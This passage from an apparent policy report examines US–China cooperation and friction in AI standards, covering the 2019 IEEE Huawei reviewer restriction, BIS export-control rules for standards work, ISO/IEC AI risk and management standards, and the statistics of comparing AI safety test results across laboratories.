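European countries hold most of the secretariats in ISO and the IEC. The European Union also steers standards through its executive, the European Commission, which can ask European standards bodies to write a standard that supports a law. Products that follow the standard are then presumed to comply with the law. In 2022 the Commission proposed that only European national bodies should decide on such standards. Kerry saw the proposal as aimed at large American and Chinese companies and thought it somewhat protectionist.

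Europe has nevertheless kept up regular contact with Chinese standards officials. The Commission, the European Free Trade Association and the three European standards organisations have paid for SESEC's expert in Beijing since 2006, which is why so much public information about SAC/SC 42 comes from a European source. In July 2026 Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs JTC 21, the AI standards committee of the European organisations CEN and CENELEC, spoke at a standards forum in Shanghai. CEN-CENELEC (2026) reports that he and other Europeans there discussed regulation, testing and possible cooperation with CESI and SAC/SC 42, but does not mention any agreement.

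These contacts affect the US–China channel even though no Americans take part in them. JTC 21 draws on SC 42's texts when it writes standards to support the EU's AI Act, so Chinese and American companies that want to sell in Europe have a reason to care what SC 42 publishes, however bad US–China relations become.

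## Export controls and the IEEE restriction on Huawei reviewers

Export-control law can disrupt standards work even when no government intends it to. In May 2019 the United States restricted what companies could supply to Huawei. Within a week the IEEE, the engineers' association behind the Wi-Fi standards, told its volunteers not to let Huawei employees review unpublished papers. The IEEE withdrew the instruction eleven days later, but the US government took five years to settle what American engineers could discuss with restricted companies in standards meetings.

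### How the IEEE works

The IEEE is a non-profit corporation organised in New York, with members in more than 160 countries. Its members do much of the work as volunteers. They help run about 200 journals and more than 1,800 conferences a year, and they carry out peer review, in which specialists read a paper and advise the journal's editor on whether to accept it.

The IEEE Standards Association, the part of IEEE that writes standards, has two kinds of working group. In individual-based groups, such as those for Ethernet and Wi-Fi, each engineer has a personal vote, usually earned by attending meetings. In entity-based groups, the members are organisations, mostly companies, and each has one vote. A finished draft then goes to a ballot, in which at least 75 per cent of voters must respond and at least 75 per cent of the votes for or against must be in favour. Countries do not vote, so American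 and Chinese companies take part directly rather than through national bodies.

The difference between the IEEE's and SC 42's admission rules turned out to matter a great deal under American law. Anyone who pays the attendance fee can attend the IEEE's standards meetings, while SC 42's working groups admit only experts whom a national body or a liaison organisation has appointed.

### How a conversation can be an export

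The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps the Entity List. It adds foreign companies, institutes and people that it reasonably believes are involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, or are at significant risk of becoming involved. Suppliers then need a licence to provide them with items covered by the Export Administration Regulations.

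The regulations cover goods, software and technology (meaning technical information). They apply to items of American origin anywhere in the world and to foreign-made goods with more than a set share of controlled American content, generally 25 per cent, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2019). Most ordinary products fall into a residual category called EAR99. Exporters can normally send these to China without a licence, but they usually need one if the recipient is on the Entity List.

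An American engineer who describes an unpublished design to a Huawei employee in Vienna, whether in conversation or by email, has exported technology. But the export regulations do not cover information that is already public or is presented at a meeting open to the interested public. For a meeting to count as open, the organisers must intend that all interested and technically qualified people can attend, charge no more than a reasonable fee, and let people take notes.

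### The events of May and June 2019

BIS listed Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States on 16 May. The IEEE's lawyers dealt with standards first, and on 19 May the IEEE Standards Association issued ground rules that still allowed employees of listed companies to attend public sessions, propose technology and vote. The last clause barred them from leadership meetings "that involve technical discussions".

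Two days later Dick Roy, a participant in the Wi-Fi working group, wrote on its mailing list that this clause seemed to contradict the permission to take part in standards meetings. He also said he found it hard to imagine leadership meetings with technical content. Kennedy (2019) sent a one-line reply in the same thread, *IEEE Standards Association Statement on Participation of BIS Entity List*. The IEEE Standards Association reissued the rules on 23 May with the disputed sentence almost unchanged.

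Meanwhile, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019), effective from 20 May, allowed companies to work with Huawei as necessary to develop 5G standards in recognised international bodies, and gave the IEEE and ISO as examples. This permission may have worried lawyers more than it reassured them, because its limit to 5G implied that other standards work might need a licence.

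On 22 May the IEEE (2019) issued guidance for its other activities. Listed companies and their employees could still join, attend open conferences and submit papers, but they could not see other people's submissions until a journal had accepted them. They also could not order IEEE merchandise, such as hats and coffee mugs, for delivery from the United States. On 24 May the IEEE added answers to common questions, explaining that a Huawei employee could remain editor-in-chief of a journal but had to let somebody else receive new submissions. *IEEE Statement on Participation of Members/Volunteers on BIS Entity List and FAQ* (Nikolich, 2019) shows that the guidance went out to the Ethernet and Wi-Fi committees on 26 May.

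The restriction became a public dispute when a screenshot of an email telling chief editors to exclude Huawei colleagues spread on Chinese social media. The IEEE confirmed the policy on 29 May, according to Editage's *IEEE revokes shortlived ban on Huawei employees from peer reviewing manuscripts* (2019). In its statement, which 嗜橙 reposted for Chinese readers in *IEEE声明* (2019), the IEEE said that compliance should have "minimal impact" on members around the world.

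Zhang Haixia, a nanotechnology researcher at Peking University, resigned from two IEEE boards in protest over the restriction. The China Computer Federation, the country's main association of computer scientists, said on 30 May that it would suspend cooperation with the IEEE's publications division, according to a Xinhua report in SiliconIndia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*.

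The Commerce Department clarified the rules on 31 May. On 2 June, José Moura, the IEEE's president, told members that Huawei employees could edit and review papers again (Moura 2019, *A message from the IEEE President*). Zhang said she would rejoin.

### What the law required and what the lawyers feared

The law on reviewing papers did not change between 22 May and 2 June. In its new guidance, the IEEE explained that editing and reviewing "fit within the published information exemption" (IEEE (2019)). That exemption already covered manuscripts that authors send to a journal's editors or reviewers, intending to publish them. The IEEE had relied on the same paragraph in its rules of 19 May, for material submitted to the organisers of open conferences. The restriction on reviewers therefore came from the lawyers' caution, and the law probably never required it.

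The lawyers had reasons to be careful. Violations can lead to large fines or prison. A paper under review is confidential, and if the journal rejects it, the public may never see it. The government had just named the IEEE in a licence, and Moura later cited this in *IEEE President's Column* as part of the background to the IEEE's quick reaction. The IEEE had also been through a similar dispute with the Treasury, which runs a separate system of economic sanctions. In 2003 the Treasury ruled that American publishers needed a licence to edit papers from Iran, but reversed itself the next year.

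The answers of 24 May show that the lawyers aimed to admit Huawei employees unless this created "a significant risk" that somebody would accuse the IEEE of breaking the rules. They accepted that a closed leadership session might be unlikely to touch on controlled information, but they could not say that it never happened. An organisation that can be taken to court for admitting someone, but faces no legal penalty for excluding them, will tend to exclude more people than the law requires.

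Standards work was handled differently because it carried real legal risk. The table compares the IEEE's first guidance with its 2 June version (IEEE, 2019), which relaxed most of the rules for employees of companies on the Entity List.

| Activity of a Huawei employee | 19–24 May | 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Attend open standards meetings, propose texts, vote | Allowed | Allowed |
| Review a paper before acceptance | Barred | Allowed |
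| Serve as editor-in-chief | Allowed, if somebody else received submissions | Allowed |
| Discuss elections or logistics in closed leadership meetings | Allowed | Allowed |
| Discuss technical matters in closed meetings | Barred | Barred |
| Order a mug from the United States | Barred | Allowed, to a home address |

Moura later wrote that peer review had been the only exception to normal participation. But the guidance also kept Huawei employees out of closed technical discussions, both before and after the reversal. He was right that the IEEE had never imposed the total ban that some social media posts claimed. Thompson, a veteran of the Ethernet and Wi-Fi committees, complained in his email *Huawei issue*, sent after the reversal, that the IEEE still had to fix the rules for standards discussions and governance. He thought this vital to its standing as a worldwide standards body, and said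 that 3GPP, the mobile-network body, was by contrast pushing back.

Other industry groups also restricted Huawei that May. The Wi-Fi Alliance, which certifies wireless devices, limited Huawei's part in activities covered by the American order, and the SD Association, which sets standards for memory cards, removed the company from its list of members. Both reversed these decisions within weeks. The order's effect on a group depended mainly on how openly the group worked. *Export Restrictions, Membership Organizations and Huawei* (2019), an analysis on a website about standards consortia, predicted a significant impact on most standards organisations but almost none on most open-source projects, which do their work in public.

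### The advisory opinion of August 2019

On 19 August 2019 the government extended the temporary licence but removed the clause on 5G standards, which made closed standards work more difficult. ANSI, which had relied on the exclusions for public information in a June letter to BIS, said the removal generally matched its position (ANSI's *Commerce Department Extends Waiver to US Companies for Limited Business with Huawei* (2019)).

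The same day BIS published an opinion on what standards groups could do without a licence. Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities in the Standards Setting or Development* (2019) listed activities that needed one if they released non-public technology covered by the regulations to any listed company:

- taking part in a non-public working group, study group or committee meeting, in person or by video
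- sending such technology by email, or sharing it in a closed document store
- giving presentations or demonstrations behind closed doors
- sharing drafts of position papers without intending to make their contents public

The IEEE's open sessions could continue under this reading. SC 42 faced more legal risk because its working groups meet in private and exchange drafts through a closed system. Its members could argue that their drafts were intended for publication, but the opinion gave them little certainty. American experts had to decide at each meeting whether everything they said would eventually become public.

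### The rules of 2020, 2022 and 2024

BIS replaced the opinion with a formal rule in June 2020 and then widened it twice.

| Rule | Who could receive information without a licence | What it covered | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Huawei and its listed affiliates | EAR99 technology, and technology controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons | Work on a standard in a "standards organization", as the government defined it |
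| September 2022 | All parties listed under the Entity List's main provision | The same level of technology and software, plus some encryption | Work towards a standard that the group intends to publish |
| July 2024 | Any party under BIS's restrictions on particular users | The same as in 2022 | The standard is already public, or the group intends to publish it |

"Controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons" describes a low tier of the government's control list, which mainly affects exports to countries such as Iran.

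By June 2020 the Entity List included 114 of Huawei's foreign affiliates. In *Release of “Technology” to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020), the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that Huawei was still taking part in many important standards bodies alongside American companies, and tied American technological leadership to companies' ability to work in those bodies. The Commerce Department said it did not want the listing to keep American companies out of these bodies "despite Huawei's pervasive participation", according to International Trade Compliance Update (2020). The Semiconductor Industry Association (2020) fully agreed with this justification and said the prohibitions had particularly affected its members.

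The 2020 rule helped with Huawei but not with other listed companies. In October 2019 the government had added several Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, including SenseTime and iFlytek. American engineers often could not tell whether such a company was taking part in a meeting, because standards groups record the country behind a proposal but not always the employer. Some companies therefore stopped sharing information, and standards bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), which issued the rule, later gave this account of its effects.

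The 2022 rule covered SenseTime, iFlytek and most other listed companies. It did not cover the more than 400 parties that BIS had by then added to the list under other provisions, nor did it cover foreign military users or the special controls on Russia and Belarus. One organisation told BIS that its lawyers would probably keep it out of any meeting that a listed party might attend. Others warned that companies shut out of a committee might write competing standards and keep quiet about security flaws they had found.

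BIS had previously authorised certain releases to certain companies. In July 2024 it took a simpler approach, excluding releases for standards work from the export regulations, regardless of who receives the information, if they meet two conditions, one on the kind of information and one on publication. BIS also clarified that the exclusion covers conformity assessment, the testing and certification of products against a standard, and continues after publication. It dropped a requirement that the standard be voluntary, because some voluntary standards later become law.

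Suppose an American expert in SC 42 emails a Huawei engineer in her working group an unpublished method for measuring how well a neural network handles corrupted images. She needs no licence, because the method is probably EAR99 (general test methods are not on the control list) and ISO intends to publish the standard. ISO charges for its standards, but BIS does not count a price as a restriction if anyone can pay it. She would need a licence to send the design of an advanced AI chip or test material explaining how to produce certain dangerous pathogens, because both are under stricter controls. She would also need one to send the image method to Huawei as private help with a product unrelated to any standard.

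BIS argued that the risk of releasing low-level technology was much smaller than the risk of "ceding, and in some cases ceasing" American participation in standards bodies. If American companies stayed away, others would write the standards, and American companies would have to redesign their products to follow them. BIS never argued that cooperation with Chinese engineers was good in itself.

The evidence for this was mostly testimony from industry. The 2022 rule drew nine relevant comments. Six said that it still held American companies back, while one organisation said that the rule had reduced its compliance work. Companies have an interest in fewer licence requirements, and BIS did not publish a count of meetings missed or proposals withheld. But the commenters' fear of penalties is plausible, since the IEEE's lawyers had reacted the same way in 2019.

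### Affiliates and later disputes

In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties. Previously, a legally separate subsidiary was usually exempt unless BIS had listed it too. After Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce, the US government suspended the new rule for a year, until 9 November 2026.

This Affiliates Rule matters less for standards than for trade. It did not amend the 2024 exclusion, so an American engineer can still share a draft that meets the two conditions with a subsidiary of Huawei. The rule would matter in closed discussions that fall outside the exclusion. In 2019 the IEEE restricted employees of an unlisted subsidiary only in entity-based groups, because the parent could take over the subsidiary's membership and direct its vote. If the rule returns, majority-owned subsidiaries will face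 the same restrictions as their parents, and the IEEE will have to restrict their employees in individual-based groups too.

A dispute similar to the one in 2019 arose in March 2026 at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, run by an American foundation. Press reports said the conference's new handbook refused services such as peer review to institutions under US sanctions and directed authors to a government search tool that also covers the Entity List. This would have affected researchers at Huawei and other large Chinese companies. Chinese scientific associations objected, and researchers threatened a boycott. Within days the organisers narrowed the rule and said they had gone further than the law required.

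The organisers had confused two legal regimes. Treasury sanctions can forbid Americans from providing services to a blocked person, whereas the Entity List restricts particular goods, software and information. The IEEE had explained this difference to its volunteers in 2019. A leading AI conference still made the mistake seven years later, which suggests that official clarifications to one organisation do not reliably reach others.

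### Who closed the channel and who could close it again

The IEEE restricted standards meetings three days after Huawei's listing and peer review six days after it. No official had ordered either step. This is a problem for functionalism, because decades of shared work did not stop the IEEE from excluding Chinese colleagues once its lawyers saw a risk of prosecution. The shared work does, however, probably explain why so many members protested.

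Accounts of the reversal differ. The South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process* (2019) linked it to a strong backlash from Chinese scientists, while Moura credited the clarification from Washington. Both probably mattered. The IEEE says it had been asking the government for guidance while the restriction was in force, and the protests made a slow answer more damaging. But the protests could not have removed the legal risk, and only the Commerce Department could clarify how it interpreted its own regulations.

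American industry did more than Chinese protest to bring about the later rules. The chip makers and standards organisations that commented on them wanted access to meetings, and the government came to see their absence as a loss of national influence. The bargaining account would predict something close to this, because a country that leaves the negotiations still has to accept the standard that others choose. But if officials came to believe that China gains more from these meetings than the United States does, the same concern for national advantage would be a reason to end access to them.

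BIS could withdraw the 2024 rule quickly. The law behind export controls exempts its rules from the usual requirement for advance notice and public comment, and the 2024 rule took effect the day it was published. If BIS withdrew it, the IEEE's open standards meetings could probably continue, because they rely on the older exclusion for public information. SC 42's private working groups would face the same uncertainty they did in August 2019.

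## Shared vocabulary and risk management, and what each country does with them

While the US government was rewriting its export rules, American and Chinese experts in SC 42 finished three documents that organisations in both countries now use. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) defines AI terms, ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) describes how to manage the risks of an AI system, and ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for organisations that build or use one. The two countries have largely accepted the same terms and sequence of risk management steps, but they disagree on which harms to look for.

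### Common terms

ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI terms and explains the concepts behind them. Standards Australia's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), an unchanged Australian edition, groups the terms under seven headings: AI, data, machine learning, neural networks, trustworthiness, natural language processing and computer vision. It defines an AI system, for example, as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Because this definition depends on what a system produces, not how it works, it covers both spam filters and chatbots.

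Agreed terms are especially useful between English and Chinese. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from attackers), so an English reader of a Chinese document on AI *anquan* often can't tell which one the writer means.

The standard was published a few months before ChatGPT was released, and SC 42 has since drafted an amendment on generative AI, which national bodies voted on between August and November 2025. ISO/IEC (2025), the draft, defines a generative AI system as one "based on techniques and models that aim to generate new content". It defines a foundation model as one that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks. A large language model has "a large number of parameters", the values adjusted during training, but the draft does not say how many. A government that wants its rules to apply only to the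 most powerful models will have to choose its own threshold.

The draft also describes AI alignment as the effort to match AI systems and their results with human values and expectations, without specifying whose values. Both governments can easily accept that wording, but it does not resolve any disagreement about values. The European catalogue entry, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), lists 17 March 2027 as the amendment's publication date.

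### A small firm's chatbot under ISO/IEC 23894

ISO/IEC 23894 applies an older general standard, ISO 31000, to AI. Both define risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An objective might be customers' safety, profit or social stability, so two organisations with different objectives can follow the same process and find different risks.

In ISO/IEC's (2024) summary, the process starts with setting the context and criteria. Risk assessment (identification, analysis and evaluation) comes next, followed by treatment and monitoring. Communication and record-keeping continue throughout. Annexes describe common objectives and sources of risk, and match the steps to the stages of an AI system's life cycle.

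Suppose a twelve-person gas boiler repair firm puts a chatbot on its website, using a large supplier's language model. The owner first sets the context by writing down what the chatbot is for (prices, bookings and simple faults), who will use it and which laws apply. She also sets her criteria. She might accept losses of up to £1,000 a month from misquoted prices, but no more than one dangerous answer in ten years.

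She then identifies the risks. The chatbot might invent a price, reveal another customer's address, or tell somebody who smells gas to relight the boiler. The causes could be an out-of-date manual, the model's tendency to make things up, or a visitor who tries to trick it.

Analysis means estimating how likely each risk is and how bad the result would be. Her staff ask the chatbot 200 questions about gas smells and get two dangerous answers, an error rate of 1 per cent. Customers ask about 50 such questions a month, so the firm should expect about six dangerous answers a year. An estimate based on only two errors is uncertain, and the true rate could be three times as high. The chatbot also misquotes 3 per cent of the 1,000 prices it gives each month, and each error costs £20 on average, for a total of £600 a month.

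In the evaluation she compares these results with her criteria. The £600 is within her limit, but six dangerous answers a year is 60 times her limit for such answers, so that risk needs treatment.

She could remove the chatbot, but first she tries a filter that answers any message about gas, smells or fumes with the emergency number. If the filter catches 95 per cent of them, the firm can still expect a dangerous answer about every three years. A broader filter that catches 99 per cent would reduce this to about one every 17 years, though it would also catch more harmless questions. Her staff also read a sample of conversations every month and repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

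The owner chose every limit in this example because ISO/IEC 23894 does not set any. A Chinese firm could follow the same steps and add a criterion that the chatbot must never produce content the Chinese government prohibits. It would then reject a chatbot that the first firm would accept, and both would have followed the guidance correctly.

### Managing the whole organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation rather than to a single system. It sets requirements that an auditor can check, whereas ISO/IEC 23894 offers only guidance. Managers must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit their own work and correct the faults they find. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where data came from and giving staff a way to report concerns. The organisation must explain which controls it uses and why it leaves out the others.

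The boiler firm, for instance, would have to show that somebody is responsible for reading the monthly sample and actually reads it. The auditor would not decide whether one dangerous answer in ten years is a sensible limit, so countries with quite different views of acceptable risk can use the same management standard.

### The Chinese-led project on generative AI

CESI, which runs China's mirror committee for SC 42, described the subcommittee's work as moving from terminology towards risk management for generative AI, in slides that SESEC (2025) circulated. China's main contribution to that shift is ISO/IEC TS 25568, a technical specification with guidance on addressing the risks of generative AI systems.

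In April, SAC, China's national body, filled in an ISO proposal form (2024) for the project, with Qing An of Alibaba as project leader. This was probably the proposal that national bodies later approved by 23 votes to 6. In October, the committee circulated a second form, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), with SC 42 itself as the proposer and its committee manager, Heather Benko of ANSI, as the contact. Her job includes handling such forms, so her name doesn't mean that the United States supported the project.

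The document's scope is to set out objectives for generative AI systems, identify the sources of risk at each stage of a system's life and the parties who face them, and give guidance on analysing, treating and controlling the risks.

The proposers justified the project by pointing to gaps in the existing standards. In their view, ISO/IEC 23894 lacked objectives and risk sources specific to generative AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 lacked specific controls for it. They also argued that no standard defined who was responsible for which risk, and that it was inefficient to hold companies responsible for stages they could not control. Their list of new or worsened risks included:

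- easier access to dangerous knowledge, such as how to make weapons or malicious software
- false output that misleads people or other software
- manipulation of people who rely on the system too much
- leaks of personal information and breaches of copyright
- attacks that use the instructions typed into the system

ISO's draft of the same title, which accompanied the form, went further on responsibility. It stated that the developer of a model finds it hard to manage malicious users, and treated this as a task for the companies that offer products or services built on the model. Alibaba has a commercial interest in this point because it releases models that anyone can download and run. So does Meta, which has done the same in the United States. A dispute over the clause might therefore divide companies by business model more than by country.

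The draft contained eight objectives, including human autonomy, accuracy, fairness and the avoidance of catastrophic threats. But the sections on analysing each risk, treatment and controls had only headings, so the committee was voting on a list of concerns before anyone had written down how a company should measure or reduce them.

The dates in this table come from the two forms, DIN's *Information technology* (2025) and ISO/IEC's project entries of October 2024, July 2025 and May 2026.

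| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 April 2024 | SAC's proposal form |
| 30 October 2024 | SC 42 opens the ballot on the new project |
| 22 January 2025 | Ballot closes |
| 12 February 2025 | Project begins in Working Group 3, on trustworthiness |
| 21 July 2025 | ISO/IEC record the project at the preparatory stage |
| 8 May 2026 | Committee draft goes to national bodies |
| 20 January 2027 | Publication date planned in April 2024 |

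The committee draft was due to circulate on 20 August 2025 but came more than eight months late. ISO/IEC's entries record no later stage. Because of the comment period, the vote on publication could not normally have begun before July 2026. If the later steps slip as much as the committee draft did, the specification will appear in autumn 2027.

TS 25568 takes the term "generative AI" from the earlier amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 and its risk process from the earlier ISO/IEC 23894. This is a modest example of the technical spillover Ernst Haas described, because the work stayed in the same committee and led only to more voluntary guidance.

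### What China does at home

A country can adopt an international standard identically, with only editorial changes, or in a modified version that marks and explains its technical differences. A national text that departs further doesn't count as an adoption. SESEC reported in July 2025 that China's mirror committee had adopted two SC 42 standards, on AI terminology and AI management systems. China had also identically adopted ISO 31000, on which ISO/IEC 23894 is based.

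China wrote its own standard for AI risk management, GB/T 46347-2025, which SAC published in October 2025. Its title translates as "Artificial intelligence — Risk management capability assessment". It draws on ISO/IEC 23894, the Chinese edition of ISO 31000, and the AI Safety Governance Framework of TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. Its description of the risk process takes guidance from ISO/IEC 23894, but the standard is "neither an adoption nor a modification" of that document, according to SESEC.

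The main difference is that assessors grade organisations under the Chinese standard, GB/T 46347. They score a company in six areas (planning, communication, assessment, treatment, monitoring and review) and place it on a scale from an initial level to an optimisation level. The boiler firm could use ISO/IEC 23894 without being assessed, but its customers could ask for its grade under GB/T 46347. The Chinese standard also lists the core sources of risk: algorithmic discrimination, data bias, privacy infringement, misuse of deepfakes, and "information cocoons", in which people see only what already suits them.

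SESEC reported in 2026 that CESI had announced pilot assessments in the software, internet, finance and defence industries. Chinese defence companies may now use ISO/IEC 23894, which US experts helped to write. An American critic of standards cooperation could object to this, but ISO sells the standard to anybody, and advice to identify a risk before analysing it gives no one a military advantage. European companies use the same guidance, so SESEC expects those that have prepared for the EU's AI Act to find much of the Chinese assessment familiar.

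The mirror committee discussed a Chinese counterpart to TS 25568 in December 2025. The counterpart's main drafters, from Alibaba Cloud, also contribute to the international text and used its framework for their national proposal. But one of them told the meeting that the international specifications were unlikely to apply directly in China, and expected changes too large for even a modified adoption. Many of the Chinese experts present wanted to publish the national standard quickly, even before the international one, to gain a first-mover advantage.

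The same company is leading the international text and preparing a substantially different one for its home market, which weakens the case for treating Chinese leadership of a project as a sign that China will follow the result. The drafters may need a document that fits Chinese law, which other countries have no reason to copy. They may also hope that an early national standard will influence the final international wording. SESEC's account supports the first explanation more directly, but both could be true.

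### What the United States does at home

The United States also wrote its own risk framework, the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST, the federal standards institute, published in January 2023 for voluntary use. Its four functions are Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (context and the identification of risks), Measure (testing and analysis) and Manage (priorities and responses). NIST adapted its definition of an AI system partly from ISO/IEC 22989 and its definition of risk from ISO 31000.

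NIST has also published "crosswalks" that match parts of its framework with the corresponding clauses of ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001. A company that has followed the framework can use them to see which ISO clauses it has already covered. The table roughly compares the three processes.

| ISO/IEC 23894 | GB/T 46347 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scope, context and criteria | Planning | Map, Govern |
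| Identification | Assessment | Map |
| Analysis | Assessment | Measure |
| Evaluation | Assessment | Manage |
| Treatment | Treatment | Manage |
| Monitoring and review | Monitoring, review | Measure, Manage |
| Communication and consultation | Communication | Govern, Map |

The similarities come partly from a shared source, ISO 31000, which predates SC 42. The two countries might therefore have arrived at similar steps without meeting in the committee. SC 42 more plausibly contributed the parts specific to AI, such as the lists of risk sources and the agreed vocabulary.

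American companies use the ISO documents alongside NIST's framework. ANSI, the US national body, recommends the risk guidance to organisations in its blog post *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*. Amazon Web Services announced in November 2024 that auditors had certified it to ISO/IEC 42001, and the AI company Anthropic made a similar announcement in January 2025. These certificates cover how the companies manage AI, so they provide little evidence about whether a particular model is safe.

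### The same steps with different lists

The differences are clearest in what each side counts as a harm from generative AI. NIST's generative AI profile, published in July 2024, lists twelve risks, including dangerous information about weapons, false output, privacy, bias, intellectual property and the environmental impact of computing. China's national standard on the safety of generative AI services, in effect since November 2025, begins its list with content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert state power. It also covers discrimination, privacy and intellectual property, so the lists overlap a good deal. But a model that answers questions about Chinese politics freely could violate the Chinese standard without raising any concern under NIST's profile.

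It is also unclear how strictly either list binds developers. NIST's profile is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the Chinese standard as *Cybersecurity Technology* and added a note doubting whether China can enforce the stricter provisions, given the fierce competition among its AI companies.

The first draft of TS 25568 contained traces of both lists. It included warnings about "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content", which is also the name of one of NIST's twelve risks, and about people's "emotional entanglement" with AI systems, a phrase NIST uses too. This wording probably came from NIST. The draft also said that generated content should align with "mainstream social values and objective laws", which resembles the language of Chinese internet regulation. Delegates from other countries had good reason to question that phrase, and the working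 group had almost 15 months to change the text before the committee draft.

American priorities change too. The White House's July 2025 AI plan called for revising the NIST framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The first draft of TS 25568 has objectives on false information and fairness. American delegates who supported those subjects in 2024 might therefore have different instructions by the final vote, even if Chinese experts had made no changes to the text.

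The record fits the bargaining account better than the functionalist one. Both countries gain from common terms, and China adopted the standards on vocabulary and management. On risk, where a common list could restrict what a government prohibits or permits, each country kept its own document and linked it to the ISO text. The two countries have cooperated, but only on terms and procedure. A company that sells a chatbot in both countries can use one set of terms and much of the same paperwork, but it has to test the chatbot against two lists of harms.

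## Testing standards and whether results can be compared

A company that tests its chatbot against both the American and the Chinese list of harms gets two sets of scores. Regulators and customers can rely on those scores only if another laboratory would get roughly the same results. American and Chinese experts have worked together on this problem in SC 42, but the resulting documents mostly specify what laboratories should record and leave the scoring to each laboratory. Two laboratories can therefore follow the same standard and still publish scores that aren't comparable.

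### One model, two results

Suppose two laboratories test the same model with the same 200 harmful requests. Laboratory A counts an answer as unsafe only if it fully complies with the request, and finds 12 unsafe answers, or 6 per cent. Laboratory B also counts partial compliance, such as an answer that begins with a refusal and then explains half the method. It finds 30, or 15 per cent.

A different set of 200 requests would have given slightly different counts, so each laboratory reports a range. The Wilson interval, a common method for percentages, gives the range for a share *p* of *n* answers as

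(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. Laboratory A's range is about 3.5 to 10.2 per cent and laboratory B's is about 10.7 to 20.6 per cent. The ranges do not overlap, so a reader might conclude that the laboratories had tested different models. But the interval only allows for luck in the choice of requests. It cannot correct for a difference in the scoring rule.

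If both laboratories graded the same 200 answers, they agreed on 182, or 91 per cent. But most answers are safe under either rule, so graders who labelled answers at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 81 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore only 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Before laboratories can compare results, a test standard has to fix at least five things:

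- The system version. Companies update models without always renaming them, and a chatbot's answers also depend on its settings, its hidden instructions and any filters around the model.
- The inputs. Laboratories need the same requests, in the same language and wording, with the same number of attempts at each.
- The scoring rule. This covers what counts as unsafe and who decides, since many laboratories use a second AI model as the grader.
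- The sample size. At a rate of 6 per cent, a laboratory needs about 2,200 requests to bring the margin down to one percentage point either way. Even if it finds no unsafe answers in 200, the true rate could be as high as 1.9 per cent.
- The reporting of uncertainty. A laboratory that checks twelve kinds of harm separately, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if the checks are independent.

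### The Chinese-led standard on classification

Chinese experts led the development of ISO/IEC TS 4213, a technical specification that deals with several of these points for classification (sorting items into categories such as spam and not spam). A Chinese-led text can become another country's national standard without changes, as this one did when India adopted the 2022 version as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023).

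The specification sets out five steps. The laboratory chooses the task, specifies the metrics, prepares the data and equipment, collects the model's outputs, and calculates the results. It must use the same test data for every model it compares, and that data must not overlap with the models' training data. It must not change the hardware or software during the assessment. It should also report where the test data came from, how it established the correct labels, and whether it tested for statistical significance.

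The rule on using the same test data makes small samples more informative. Suppose model X answers 12 of 200 requests unsafely and model Y answers 22 of 200 unsafely. If the models faced different requests, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time between equally safe models. If they faced the same requests, the laboratory can use the McNemar test, one of several in the specification, which counts only the requests on which the models differ. Suppose 10 requests drew unsafe answers from both models, 2 from only X and 12 from only Y. If the models were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1.3 per cent of the time.

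Comparing test results is difficult for rival countries. Their laboratories need identical questions to make the best comparison, but developers in both countries must not see the questions in advance, because they could train their models on them.

The specification lets the laboratory choose the metric, and that choice can change the result a great deal. In one of its worked examples, a model sorts 85.9 per cent of 4,964 items into the correct one of three categories, but it recognises only 29 per cent of the items in the smallest category. The F1 score combines how many of a category's items the model finds with how often it is right when it assigns that category. The score is 63.9 per cent if the three categories count equally and 87.6 per cent if they are weighted by size. The laboratory may use either average but has to give its reason.

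If the two laboratories with the harmful requests followed the specification's advice on reporting, a reader could trace the gap between 6 and 15 per cent to their definitions of an unsafe answer, but the specification would not settle which definition to use.

The new edition, which has one Chinese and one American editor, will also cover predicting numbers, grouping similar items and making recommendations. None of these tasks involves judging free text, which most people now want to test. The edition's number in SESEC's list no longer includes "TS", so SC 42 apparently plans to publish it as a full international standard.

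### The ISO/IEC 42119 series

A joint group of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 and SC 7, the JTC 1 subcommittee for software engineering, is preparing a series of standards on testing AI. SC 42 agreed to create it at Versailles in October 2024. Only Germany abstained, and the United States did not object.

The ISO/IEC 42119 series currently has four parts. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), the final draft of the overview, describes their contents. *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), from SGS, a company that sells certification, gives the status of the first three. ISO's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, gives the status of Part 8.

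| Part | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
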